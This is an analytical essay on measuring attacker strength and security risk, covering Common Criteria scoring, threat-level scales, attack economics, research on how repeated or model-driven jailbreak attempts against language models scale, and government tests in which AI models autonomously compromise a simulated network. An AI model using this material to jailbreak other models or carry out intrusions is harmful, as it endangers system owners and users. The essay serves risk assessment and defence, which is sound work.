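There are at least two relevant measures of time: how long an attack takes overall and how long it needs access to the target. Common Criteria points out that some attacks need long preparation elsewhere but only brief access. If a system changes its key every week and an attack on the key takes two weeks, the attack cannot work. Labour is separate from both measures. A hundred people working for a day and one person working for a hundred days both put in a hundred person-days, but only the team could finish before the key changes, and only if they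 can divide up the work.

*Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, treats funding as a multiplier that can improve an attacker's other attributes but does not set the attacker's level. Money seems the natural common unit because it buys computers, staff and time, but Mateski and colleagues found it hard to translate into capability, partly because currencies change in value. A group that buys outside help also becomes easier to detect, so money can weaken an attacker in one respect.

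Price estimates are most misleading for the strongest attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, gives the example of an estimate that buying or developing a way to take over the Chrome browser costs $500,000. That may be right for an attacker starting from nothing. But an intelligence agency that already has the tool and uses it in a hundred operations pays $5,000 for each, so a defence that makes an attack cost $500,000 by that estimate may barely slow the agency down.

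### Adding up points

Most attacks take several resources at once, so evaluators often combine them. Common Criteria does this with a score called attack potential, which adds up points for five factors. The table applies the 2022 edition's points to an invented attack in which someone extracts the master code from a model of electronic safe.

| Factor | Points available | The invented attack | Score |
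|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | Six weeks | 7 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | A manual that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | An afternoon with two safes | 1 |
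| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | Specialized measuring tools | 4 |
| Total | | | 21 |

A total of 0 to 9 means the attack requires Basic potential, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The invented attack requires High potential. If it works and no attack with a lower total does, the safe resists Moderate attackers but not High ones, and it fails the most demanding of the standard's five levels of vulnerability analysis. The successful attack with the lowest total determines the result, so a single oversight by the evaluators can make a product look much stronger than it is.

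The score can also fall sharply while the product stays the same. Suppose the expert publishes a program that lets anyone with a laptop open the safe in an afternoon. Time, expertise, knowledge and equipment all drop to 0, and the total falls from 21 to 1. Common Criteria acknowledges that attackers may not need expertise if they can use freely distributed tools. A rating therefore applies as of a particular date, and a buyer who reads it three years later needs to know what people have published since.

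Common Criteria considers motivation when choosing how strong an attacker to assume, but assigns it no points. It notes that, except at the extremes, the probability of an attack is difficult to derive from the attacker's motivation. A high score means that an attack is hard, but does not indicate how likely anyone is to try it.

According to the standard, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Scoring requires some judgment even in simple cases. The standard's worked example gives the terminal with the secret number a total of 1, but its table seems to give at least 2, with one point for taking more than a day and one for easy access. The total is 5 if 42 hours at the terminal counts as moderate access, which the standard defines as starting at one day. All three totals are low enough to lead to the same practical verdict, but a four-point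 difference near a boundary could decide whether a product passes.

The points also do not measure effort in equal units. Lengthening an attack from one week to two adds 1 point, while lengthening it from one month to two adds 3. An attack that takes seven months and one that takes twenty years both get 19 points for time. The people who drew up the table judged a 20-point attack to be harder than a 10-point attack, but the scores do not establish that it is twice as hard.

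Totals from different tables can't be compared either. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) sets out both the general tables and the ones that European certifiers use for smartcards. If the lowest-scoring successful attack totals 20 points, an ordinary product resists Moderate attackers, but a smartcard resists only Basic ones. One reason is that the smartcard method gives separate points for discovering an attack and for repeating it, so totals tend to run higher. The separate points also show how much easier an attack is to repeat than to discover.

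O'Donoghue mainly objects that evaluators now apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for. Smartcards often share a secret key, so extracting it from one card can compromise a whole class of them, and evaluators worry mostly about physical tampering in a laboratory. A phone usually has its own key and a permanent internet connection. A remote attack that works on millions of phones would do far more harm than breaking one by hand, yet the smartcard method awards points for the number of samples an attacker destroys.

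It also barely covers attacks that combine several flaws, although O'Donoghue finds that almost every successful remote attack on the protected area of a phone's processor combines them. Common Criteria warns that its general tables may have the same problem. Several weaknesses may each look hard to exploit alone, but one can make another easier to exploit, so the product as a whole may deserve a lower rating than any of its parts suggests.

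### Sorting attackers into levels

Sandia's generic threat matrix classifies attackers, whereas Common Criteria scores attacks. Mateski and colleagues object that labels such as "hacker", "nation state" and "cyber terrorist" encourage preconceptions about what an attacker can do. The matrix uses eight numbered levels instead, with 1 the strongest. Three of its attributes describe commitment: how much the attackers will risk, how well they keep secrets, and how long they can spend preparing. The rest describe resources: technical staff, knowledge of computers and of physical systems, and the ability to get someone inside a restricted system. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Team Metrics* (2008), a level 1 attacker has hundreds of technical staff, years or decades to prepare, and a "high" rating for everything else.

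The Department of Energy's *Categorizing Threat*, which sets out the matrix in detail, explains that most detailed information about the stronger attackers is classified. The numbered levels let an official warn a power company to prepare for a level 2 attacker without revealing who the attacker is or how the government knows.

The matrix works best if an attacker's attributes rise and fall together. Mateski and colleagues assume, for example, that a group with few technical staff will not have high knowledge, because it has little capacity for research or for sharing information. Exceptions include a brilliant specialist working alone and a system administrator with a grudge, who has no staff or budget but can already log in to everything. Analysts are supposed to put such people in the nearest level. For the administrator, that would probably be a weak one, and the record would then omit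 this attacker's existing access, which matters most.

Mateski and colleagues concede that the eight levels omit these mixtures. A rival scheme from MITRE, a non-profit research organization, rates capability, intent and targeting separately, so it can describe an attacker with high capability and little intent. Mateski and colleagues reply that an analyst can pick the closest of eight levels much more easily than search a large space of combinations, and that the closest level will usually be good enough. That seems fair for an office that has to compare many government agencies every year, but less so for an agency that wants to know whether its own administrators are a danger.

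RAND built a similar scale for the theft of AI model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions of the scale's five "operational capacity" levels.

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Existing advantages |
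|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking tools |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or inside access |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

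These levels are easier to argue about than "high" or "low" because they include numbers of people and sums of money. But the budget grows tenfold from level 1 to level 2, a hundredfold to level 3, tenfold to level 4 and a hundredfold to level 5, so "one level stronger" does not mean a fixed increase.

Level 3 contains both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, who have far less money and expertise than the gangs but much better access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that RAND grouped them because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. The protective measures overlap only partly, so a company could spend an entire level 3 budget on keeping hackers out and remain highly vulnerable to a senior member of its own research team.

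The scale is also least certain at the top. RAND asked experts how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be for attackers at each level, and the experts agreed much more about levels 1 to 3 than about levels 4 and 5. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the strongest state operations they knew of had never become public, so an analyst who counted only publicly known attacks would underestimate the strongest attackers.

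### An attacker chosen by the regulator

Nuclear regulators describe an attacker, the "design basis threat", that a site must be able to withstand, so the site's operator does not have to estimate how strong its attackers will be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such descriptions in its rules since 1979. They set out the attributes of people who might try to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material, and security must defend against them "with high assurance". World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that one update covered attacks from land, water and the internet but not from the air, and added attackers who are willing to die.

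The design basis threat is a pass-or-fail standard with no unit, so a plant that would barely cope gets the same result as one with plenty to spare. It also divides responsibility between plant operators and government. NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts licence applicants from protecting a plant against attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Before strengthening the design basis threat in April 2003, NRC considered which duties belonged to the companies that protect individual plants and which to the local, state and federal bodies that protect the country.

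This arrangement means a plant's designers don't have to guess, and it lets inspectors hold every plant to the same test. It does not make stronger attackers less likely or less destructive. An attack from the air would do the same damage regardless of who was responsible for preventing it, and if each side assumes the other will handle an attacker just above the limit, neither may be prepared.

How much protection a regulator should demand is partly a political choice. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a broad revision of the security rules under a presidential order. NRC said it aimed to focus on credible risks and reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping protection strong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replied that the plan would let owners "dramatically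 weaken" their defences against terrorists to save money. Years without an attack would be consistent with either view, which is the difficulty Herley describes.

### Why one scale cannot rank every attacker

Many pairs of attackers can't be ranked, like the attackers on image classifiers who each knew something the other didn't. Mathematicians call an ordering with unranked pairs a partial order. A scale that gives every attacker a single number ranks these pairs anyway, so some of its rankings come from how it weighs resources, and a defender can't rely on them to judge who is more dangerous.

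Under the Common Criteria points system, attacks that require very different attackers can get the same score. An attack that takes a layman eight months, with public information, ordinary equipment and easy access, scores 20 points, 19 for time and 1 for access. An attack that takes an expert two weeks, with the same equipment and access but also the maker's most closely guarded secrets, scores 20 as well, with 2 for time, 6 for expertise, 11 for knowledge and 1 for access. A patient amateur can carry out only the first attack, and an expert employee who leaves the company in two weeks has time only for the second.

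The ranking of two attackers can reverse when the target changes. Suppose an outsider has $1 million and no access to a company's offices, while a clerk at the company has $1,000 and a key to the archive. The company keeps an encrypted backup on a public server, and a dollar of computing is enough to try a million of the backup's trillion possible keys. The outsider can try them all, but the clerk can try only a billion. The archive holds unencrypted papers. Assume the clerk would get them out 90% of the time and the outsider, who would have to break in, 5% of the time.

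| Attacker | Chance of reading the backup | Chance of taking the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with $1 million | 100% | 5% |
| Clerk with $1,000 and a key | 0.1% | 90% |

The outsider is a thousand times as likely as the clerk to read the backup, and the clerk is eighteen times as likely as the outsider to take the papers. Ranking the two by total expected loss depends on what each target is worth. If each is worth $1 million to the company and each attacker tries both, the expected loss is $1.05 million from the outsider and $901,000 from the clerk. If the papers are worth $5 million instead, it is $1.25 million from the outsider and $4.5 million from the clerk.

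The ranking also depends on what attackers can trade. If the outsider could bribe the clerk for access, the outsider would be at least as strong as the clerk against both targets. Common Criteria notes that its factors can substitute for one another to varying degrees, for example when better equipment saves time. But the trade may not work in reverse, since the clerk has no obvious way to turn a key into $1 million of computing.

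Some risk assessors therefore do not give attackers a general rating. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) rates attacks on machine-learning systems for one system and one chosen attacker at a time, such as an employee or a customer. The system's owner answers questions such as how easily that person could alter the model's input, and the answers affect each attack's estimated feasibility. An attack that is practical for a customer of an online shop may be impractical for a stranger trying to fool a factory camera.

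What an attacker at a given RAND level can steal also depends on the target. Model weights can take up terabytes of storage, so photographing a screen can at most help a spy steal them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the five levels to the research techniques behind AI models, which a spy might learn from a photograph or a conversation. Their experts judged several methods, including using exposed passwords and approaching former employees, feasible even for level 1 attackers, because these methods succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes. A security team that dismisses level 1 attackers because they cannot steal its weights could therefore leave its research techniques exposed.

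A defender who still wants a single figure can assume an attacker who combines the strongest capabilities of all the attackers considered, in this case $1 million and a key to the archive. A certified bound for that attacker would also hold for the outsider and the clerk. RAND's levels are defined this way, with each including all the capacities of the levels below it. The drawback is that the company may pay for defences against a combination of money and access that no real attacker has.

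## How risk grows as attackers get stronger

Defenders who have chosen a unit for attacker strength can plot adversarial risk against it. Testers can imitate only some attackers, so defenders usually draw this curve to extend it to stronger ones. How far they can safely extend it depends on what makes the risk rise. The easiest case to work out is an attacker who simply tries again.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

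chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after ten attempts, 9.5% after a hundred, 63% after a thousand and 95% after three thousand. At first, doubling the attempts almost doubles the risk. Later attempts add less, because by then an earlier one has probably worked. For any small p, it takes about 58 times as many attempts to reach a 95% chance of success as to reach a 5% chance.

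A defender who knows p can therefore calculate the whole curve, but a small p is hard to measure. By the 3/n rule, 300 failed attempts show with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1%. The chance that at least one of the next thousand attempts succeeds is nearly 100% if p is just under 1%, but only about 0.1% if p is one in a million.

The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. In the lock example, a thief who picks a key at random each time, possibly repeating some, gets in within 5,000 attempts 39% of the time. A thief who tries 5,000 different keys gets in 50% of the time. Attackers who can use each failure to work out what to try next will do better than either, while someone who keeps trying the same wrong key will never get in.

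Risk can grow simply because attackers make more attempts. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to the NCSC, the attacks involved no new weaknesses and the tools offered nothing that a typical attacker lacked, but AI let attackers work faster, more cheaply and at larger scale. The number of attempts, n, rose while each attempt's chance of success, p, stayed roughly the same. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an organisation's yearly risk of a break-in rises from about 1% with 100 attempts to about 63% with 10,000.

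### Easy targets and hard ones

The average over many targets rises much more slowly than this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed data from Hughes and colleagues, who had made repeated jailbreak attempts on several leading language models with 159 harmful requests. For each separate request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula implies. But for most of the models, the average over all the requests followed a power law:

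−log(average success after n attempts) ≈ a × n^(−b)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between models. When the average is close to 100%, the left side is roughly the share of requests that still fail. For a single request, doubling the attempts squares the chance of failure, for example from 10% to 1%. But under a power law with b = 0.3, halving the share of failures takes ten times as many attempts. Other researchers had found the same pattern when language models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

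Average risk grows slowly because the average mixes easy targets with hard ones. For example, a single attempt might work one time in 10 on a third of a company's accounts, one time in 1,000 on another third, and one time in 100,000 on the rest.

| Attempts per account | Easy accounts | Medium accounts | Hard accounts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
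| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

The average risk rises by 15 to 18 percentage points with each tenfold increase in attempts. Each individual account, however, is fairly safe up to a certain number of attempts and then quickly becomes almost certain to be compromised. The average rises smoothly only because that number differs between accounts.

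Three groups give only an approximate power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large n, the power law is exact if the density of targets with single-attempt success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it is. For example, if p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average share of failures after n attempts is 1/(n + 1), so b is 1. A smaller b means that more of the targets are very hard, so average success rises more slowly. One model in the jailbreak data, Meta's Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Average success against it rose faster than any power law would allow, because every request eventually worked within the permitted number of attempts and there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

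Extrapolating without allowing for the mixture can badly overestimate or underestimate the risk. In the table's example, the average success rate on the first attempt is 3.4%. With that rate, the formula for a single target gives a 97% chance of success after 100 attempts, but the true average is 37%. A tester who makes 100 attempts on each account will break almost none of the hard ones and may report that they are safe, although most would fall to an attacker with 100,000 attempts.

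Schaeffer and colleagues suggest estimating how success rates are distributed across targets, using the number of targets that were never broken as evidence about the hardest ones, and calculating the curve from that distribution. On artificial data with a known b, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages. It still requires an assumption about the unbroken targets, because a target that breaks once in a billion attempts and one that can never be broken look the same after a thousand failures. If some targets can never be broken, the average success rate levels off below 100%.

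### More capable attackers

A more skilled attacker starts with a higher p. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much skill matters by having 22 language models try to jailbreak 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. They removed the attackers' safety training so that a refusal to take part would not look like a lack of skill. The attackers used up to four published methods that imitate human persuasion, with as many as 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Each pair's result was the success rate of its best method.

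They measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success across all targets rose roughly in a straight line with its score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Against any one target, success followed an S-curve that depended on the gap between the attacker's and target's scores. Both patterns can hold because, as in the table of accounts, steep rises at different points can average out to something close to a straight line.

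To fit the curve, they converted scores and success rates to log-odds, where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). The gap is the attacker's logit score minus the target's, and the median fit across targets was:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When attacker and target have equal scores, the fitted success rate is 31%. Panfilov and colleagues used the fit to forecast how human testers would do against future models, assuming that a human has a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. The formula gives these values:

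| Target's score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that people will become less effective at testing models as the models overtake them. The direction is plausible, but the numbers at the bottom of the table are fragile. Raising a model's score from 95% to 98%, which takes three more correct answers per hundred questions, cuts the predicted success rate almost fivefold. The experiment used only 50 requests, so it could not measure success rates between zero and 2% or check predictions that small. The forecast also assumes that language models using these four methods are a fair substitute for people. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the human participants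 as a group did better than an automated search.

The forecast is worse for a model already in use, because its score stays fixed while attackers improve. Against a target that scores 62%, the formula gives a 31% success rate for an attacker with the same score and 68% for one that scores 80%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

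Four of the 29 targets (three sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B) resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would suggest, and the median fit excludes them. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training made these models more resistant. Llama 2 was known to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

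Llama 3 8B was also the model on which attacks eventually succeeded for every request in the data from Hughes and colleagues. It looked exceptionally strong against attackers with 25 persuasive attempts per request, but exceptionally weak against attackers who could keep sampling variations. A defender who had seen only one of these results would have predicted the other incorrectly.

The outliers also raise doubt about what a defending model's exam score measures. Developers rarely disclose how much effort they put into safety training, so Panfilov and colleagues could not separate that effort from general capability. If newer models tend to have more of both, the curve would look the same even if capability did little to protect them. The curve does predict well. When fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, it closely matched the results against closed models from Google and OpenAI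 that were not used in the fit. But a developer who built a more capable model and skimped on its safety training would have no good reason to expect the same protection.

The score is an imperfect measure of attacking skill too. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the exam's social science questions than with scores on its science and engineering questions, perhaps because persuasion depends on understanding people. But a multiple-choice exam does not test persuasion directly. A model trained specifically to attack could also be far more dangerous than other models with the same exam score, although such models have so far often done poorly against newer targets. Better attack methods also shift the whole curve, so the same attacker succeeds against more capable targets.

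### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows a much sharper rise. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI uses to test whether an AI model can carry out an entire cyberattack without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weaknesses planted for models to find, and its security controls were stronger. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that NCSC reviewed the design.

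AISI tested three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a misconfiguration gave the models internal access that AISI had not intended. The results therefore apply to an attacker who has an unrestricted copy of the model, starts with a foothold inside the network, and meets no opposition. If Sol had the same advantages, though, those advantages cannot explain why it failed and the other two models succeeded.

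Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. They provide much less information about other networks, because Zero Energy is only one target and the previous tables show how steeply the risk to a single target can rise. The result cannot show how close Sol came to succeeding.

The success rate stopped being informative once it reached 100%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack cost 61% less and took 64% less time. Once attacks always work, defenders need to measure how much money and time they take to track how the threat grows.

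NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the advance as changing the risk calculation for every organisation. A week earlier, NCSC had attributed the rise in real attacks to familiar weaknesses. The two statements are compatible because the real attackers were making more attempts with ordinary tools, while the test measured what a much stronger attacker could do.

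### Did earlier tests give warning?

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." But there had been several signs that models were improving quickly.

AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a November 2025 estimate that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months, and a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts and also solved a second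 network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

By then the tests were becoming too easy to show how much better the next model would be. The longest task took experts 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had deliberately restricted how much text each model could process. AISI acknowledged that its evidence did not indicate when AI would reach any particular level of capability, or how well it would do against defended systems.

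While Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that, given strong preliminary results, it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model's cyber capability, the level above Sol's "High". One way a model can reach "Critical" is by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something close to this.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, found a sharp increase in capability overall but smaller differences on short, separate challenges that tested individual skills. Average success in simulated network attacks rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities from 85% to 100%. Success at evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%.

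Small gains in an attacker's reliability at each step can greatly raise the success rate of a whole attack, because one failed step may ruin it. If an attack has 32 steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole attack works 3% of the time. At 95% per step it works 19% of the time, and at 99% it works 72% of the time. Real attackers can retry a step or find a way around it, so this calculation understates their chances. But it shows why a tester who sees a skill improve from 90% to 99% should not assume that the risk has risen by only a tenth.

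Evading detection would matter more on a network that people were monitoring, so the Zero Energy results may overstate how well GPT-6 Astra would do against a defended company. In Irregular's tests, the model's attacks failed against fully hardened targets. This is hard to compare with AISI's result because "fully hardened" may have meant stronger controls than Zero Energy had, and the unintended access may have made a difference. The earlier tests gave good warning that a jump was possible, but not of when it would come or which network would be compromised.

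### What a safety margin covers

Engineers handle uncertain loads by building in a margin, for example by designing a bridge to carry three times the heaviest expected traffic. A security margin works similarly if the uncertain quantity is a resource and the defender knows how risk depends on it. Suppose each attempt succeeds one time in 10,000 and a system permits ten attempts, for a risk of 0.1%. If an attacker manages 100 attempts, the risk is still only 1%. Longer keys give a much larger margin against faster computers.

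A defender's safety margin shrinks as attackers become more skilled. If a network could withstand attacks eight times as long as today's models can manage, the length of attack that models can manage would have to double three times to use up that margin. This would take 24 months on AISI's earlier trend and about 14 on its later one, but a single new model that beats both trends might do so at once.

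Some defenders have a margin only because attackers cannot get unrestricted copies of the best models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long that margin lasts. It examined open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can often remove. These models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in closed models' performance, so the figure is a rough guide to how long defenders have to prepare.

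The curve fitted in Panfilov and colleagues' study can be used to estimate how much more capable a target must be than its attacker. To keep the predicted attack success rate at 5% against an attacker that scores 62%, the target has to score about 85%. If the attacker improves to 75%, the predicted rate rises to 13%, and if it matches the target's score, to 31%. The calculation does not account for new attack methods, which would change the curve.

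How much warning a defender gets also depends on how many targets they are responsible for. An insurer that covers thousands of separate systems may see claims rise gradually as attackers improve, because the weakest systems are breached first. The owner of one system has no such early losses to learn from. If that system is an account the owner thinks is equally likely to be easy, medium or hard, as defined in the earlier table, a sensible estimate of the risk after 100 attempts is the average, 37%. The actual risk is near 100%, 10% or 0.1%, and the estimate rises smoothly with the number of attempts only because the owner does not know which type of account it is.

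Even the insurer's smooth average depends on the systems having different weaknesses. If most of them run the same software, one newly discovered flaw can expose them all on the same day and bring in all their claims at once. A margin in the number of attempts doesn't protect against such a discovery.

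## What an attack costs and what it earns

The previous section's curves describe what attackers of a given strength could do, but many attacks that would work never happen because they wouldn't pay. An attacker who wants money acts only if:

chance of success × gain > cost

If an attack works 20% of the time and costs $20,000, it loses money on average against any target worth less than $100,000 to the attacker. If the cost falls to $200, that threshold falls to $1,000. Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the cost includes finding suitable victims, breaking in and turning access into money. Derbyshire (2022) studied professionals who attack systems to test them, and in *Anticipating Adversary Cost* describes an attacker's costs as time, money and risk.

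The attacker's gain may be very different from the victim's loss. A thief might sell a clinic's patient records for $5,000 and leave the clinic with $2 million in legal bills. A profit-seeking attacker picks the most profitable action, which may not be the most damaging, so the expected loss is at most the adversarial risk and may be far lower.

The profit condition also means that a small drop in the cost of an attack can sharply increase the risk. Suppose a target is worth $90,000 to thieves, so that an attack with a 20% success rate earns $18,000 on average. If the attack costs $20,000, nobody attacks. If the cost drops to $17,000, the attack becomes profitable, and the owner faces a 20% chance of a break-in. The owner cannot tell from years without an attack how close the cost is to the $18,000 threshold.

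### The cost to break a system

Defenders usually can't ask attackers what an attack costs, so Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposes using a market to find out. Schechter defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A software company can offer a reward for every new vulnerability, fix each one that people report, and keep the offer open until the reports stop. If the reward is $50,000 and nobody claims it any more, the company can say that its product costs at least $50,000 to break. A competitor can set an upper limit by offering to buy a working attack on the same product. If somebody sells one for $30,000, a criminal could have bought it for that price.

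To avoid overpaying, the company can start with a low reward and raise it gradually. A tester who could find a flaw for $2,000 might want to wait until the reward reaches $20,000, but another who could find it for $3,000 would probably claim it before then.

The lower limit is reliable only if people who find flaws would rather report them than use or sell them. Someone who spends $5,000 finding a flaw and can sell it to a criminal for $200,000 has no reason to accept $50,000 from the company. Reports might then stop even though the product is cheap to break. An intelligence agency that wants to keep its methods secret would not report a flaw at any likely price.

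Schechter acknowledges that a high cost to break protects less if attackers can spread it over many thefts, as in RAND's browser example. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculate what an unreported flaw is worth to a thief who uses it on one similar victim after another until somebody discovers and repairs it:

value of the flaw = (chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × penalty) / chance that each theft exposes the flaw

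Suppose a thief can use the same software flaw against many victims. Each theft has an 80% chance of yielding $10,000 and a 1% chance of leading to a conviction as bad for the thief as losing $300,000, so the expected profit is $5,000 per theft. If each theft also has a 5% chance of exposing the flaw, the thief can expect to use it 20 times, which makes the flaw worth $100,000. The thief could profitably spend $90,000 on finding it, even though no victim has more than $10,000 to steal. An organisation that compares the cost of an attack only with the value of its own data will therefore underestimate its risk.

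By the same formula, victims can help one another by sharing information. If this raises the chance of exposure from 5% to 10%, the flaw's value halves, even if no more thieves go to prison. In this example, halving the chance of success from 80% to 40% would reduce the value further, to $20,000, because the expected penalty stays the same.

A thief can also automate the attack and rob many victims at once, before anyone repairs the flaw. Schechter and Smith assume that a thief detected at any one victim may lose all the loot. If each extra victim holds $10,000 and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of losing everything, the thief does best by attacking 500 victims, with a 50% chance of keeping $5 million. With more victims, the added risk to the existing loot would outweigh the extra gain.

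### Why many weak systems escape

Most internet users ignore most security precautions, yet most escape regular harm. Herley thinks they escape partly because there are too few attackers. If there were two million cybercriminals and two billion users, there would be a thousand users for each criminal, so most users could not have a persistent attacker of their own.

Some attacks, such as spam and viruses, cost little more for a million victims than for a thousand. Everyone needs protection against these, but Herley finds that they are a minority of attack types. Attacks that take human effort for each victim, such as guessing a password from someone's hobbies, become very expensive on a large scale, so the attacker has to choose victims carefully.

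Profitable victims are rare and look much like everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even, the attacker must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among other people. In the data Herley cites, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among people with breast cancer as among people without it. A test that good would improve the attacker's success rate only from one in 10,000 to about one in 690.

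Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, consider people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of customers, and it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attacker gets into one account for every million customers tried. If that account holds $100, the attack pays only if it costs less than a hundredth of a cent per customer. If 100 competing attackers try this, they all get into the same account, and each earns an average of $1 from a million attempts.

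Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-efforts defence, because the combined precautions of many users make the attack unprofitable, which protects careless users too. It works only while attackers cannot tell who is careless. An attacker who wants one particular person's account doesn't care about the average customer and will look for that person's weakest point. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that attackers who spend effort on each victim need wealth to be visible and concentrated in few hands.

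Even a successful break-in may earn very little. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. Herley reports that the supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. Around 2011, criminals could sell control of a thousand infected computers for only $100 to $180, though these prices are old. Herley also mentions ransomware, which makes victims pay to recover their own files. If the payment is irreversible, attackers don't need mules, so they can profit from more victims without getting better at breaking in.

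Thieves may also ignore a workable attack because an easier one pays as well. In 2010 researchers found a way to use European payment cards without knowing the PIN. Florêncio and Herley explain that thieves had little need for it, since European shops also accepted American cards that had no such protection. Once American cards improve, the attack on European cards becomes more attractive, even though those cards are no weaker.

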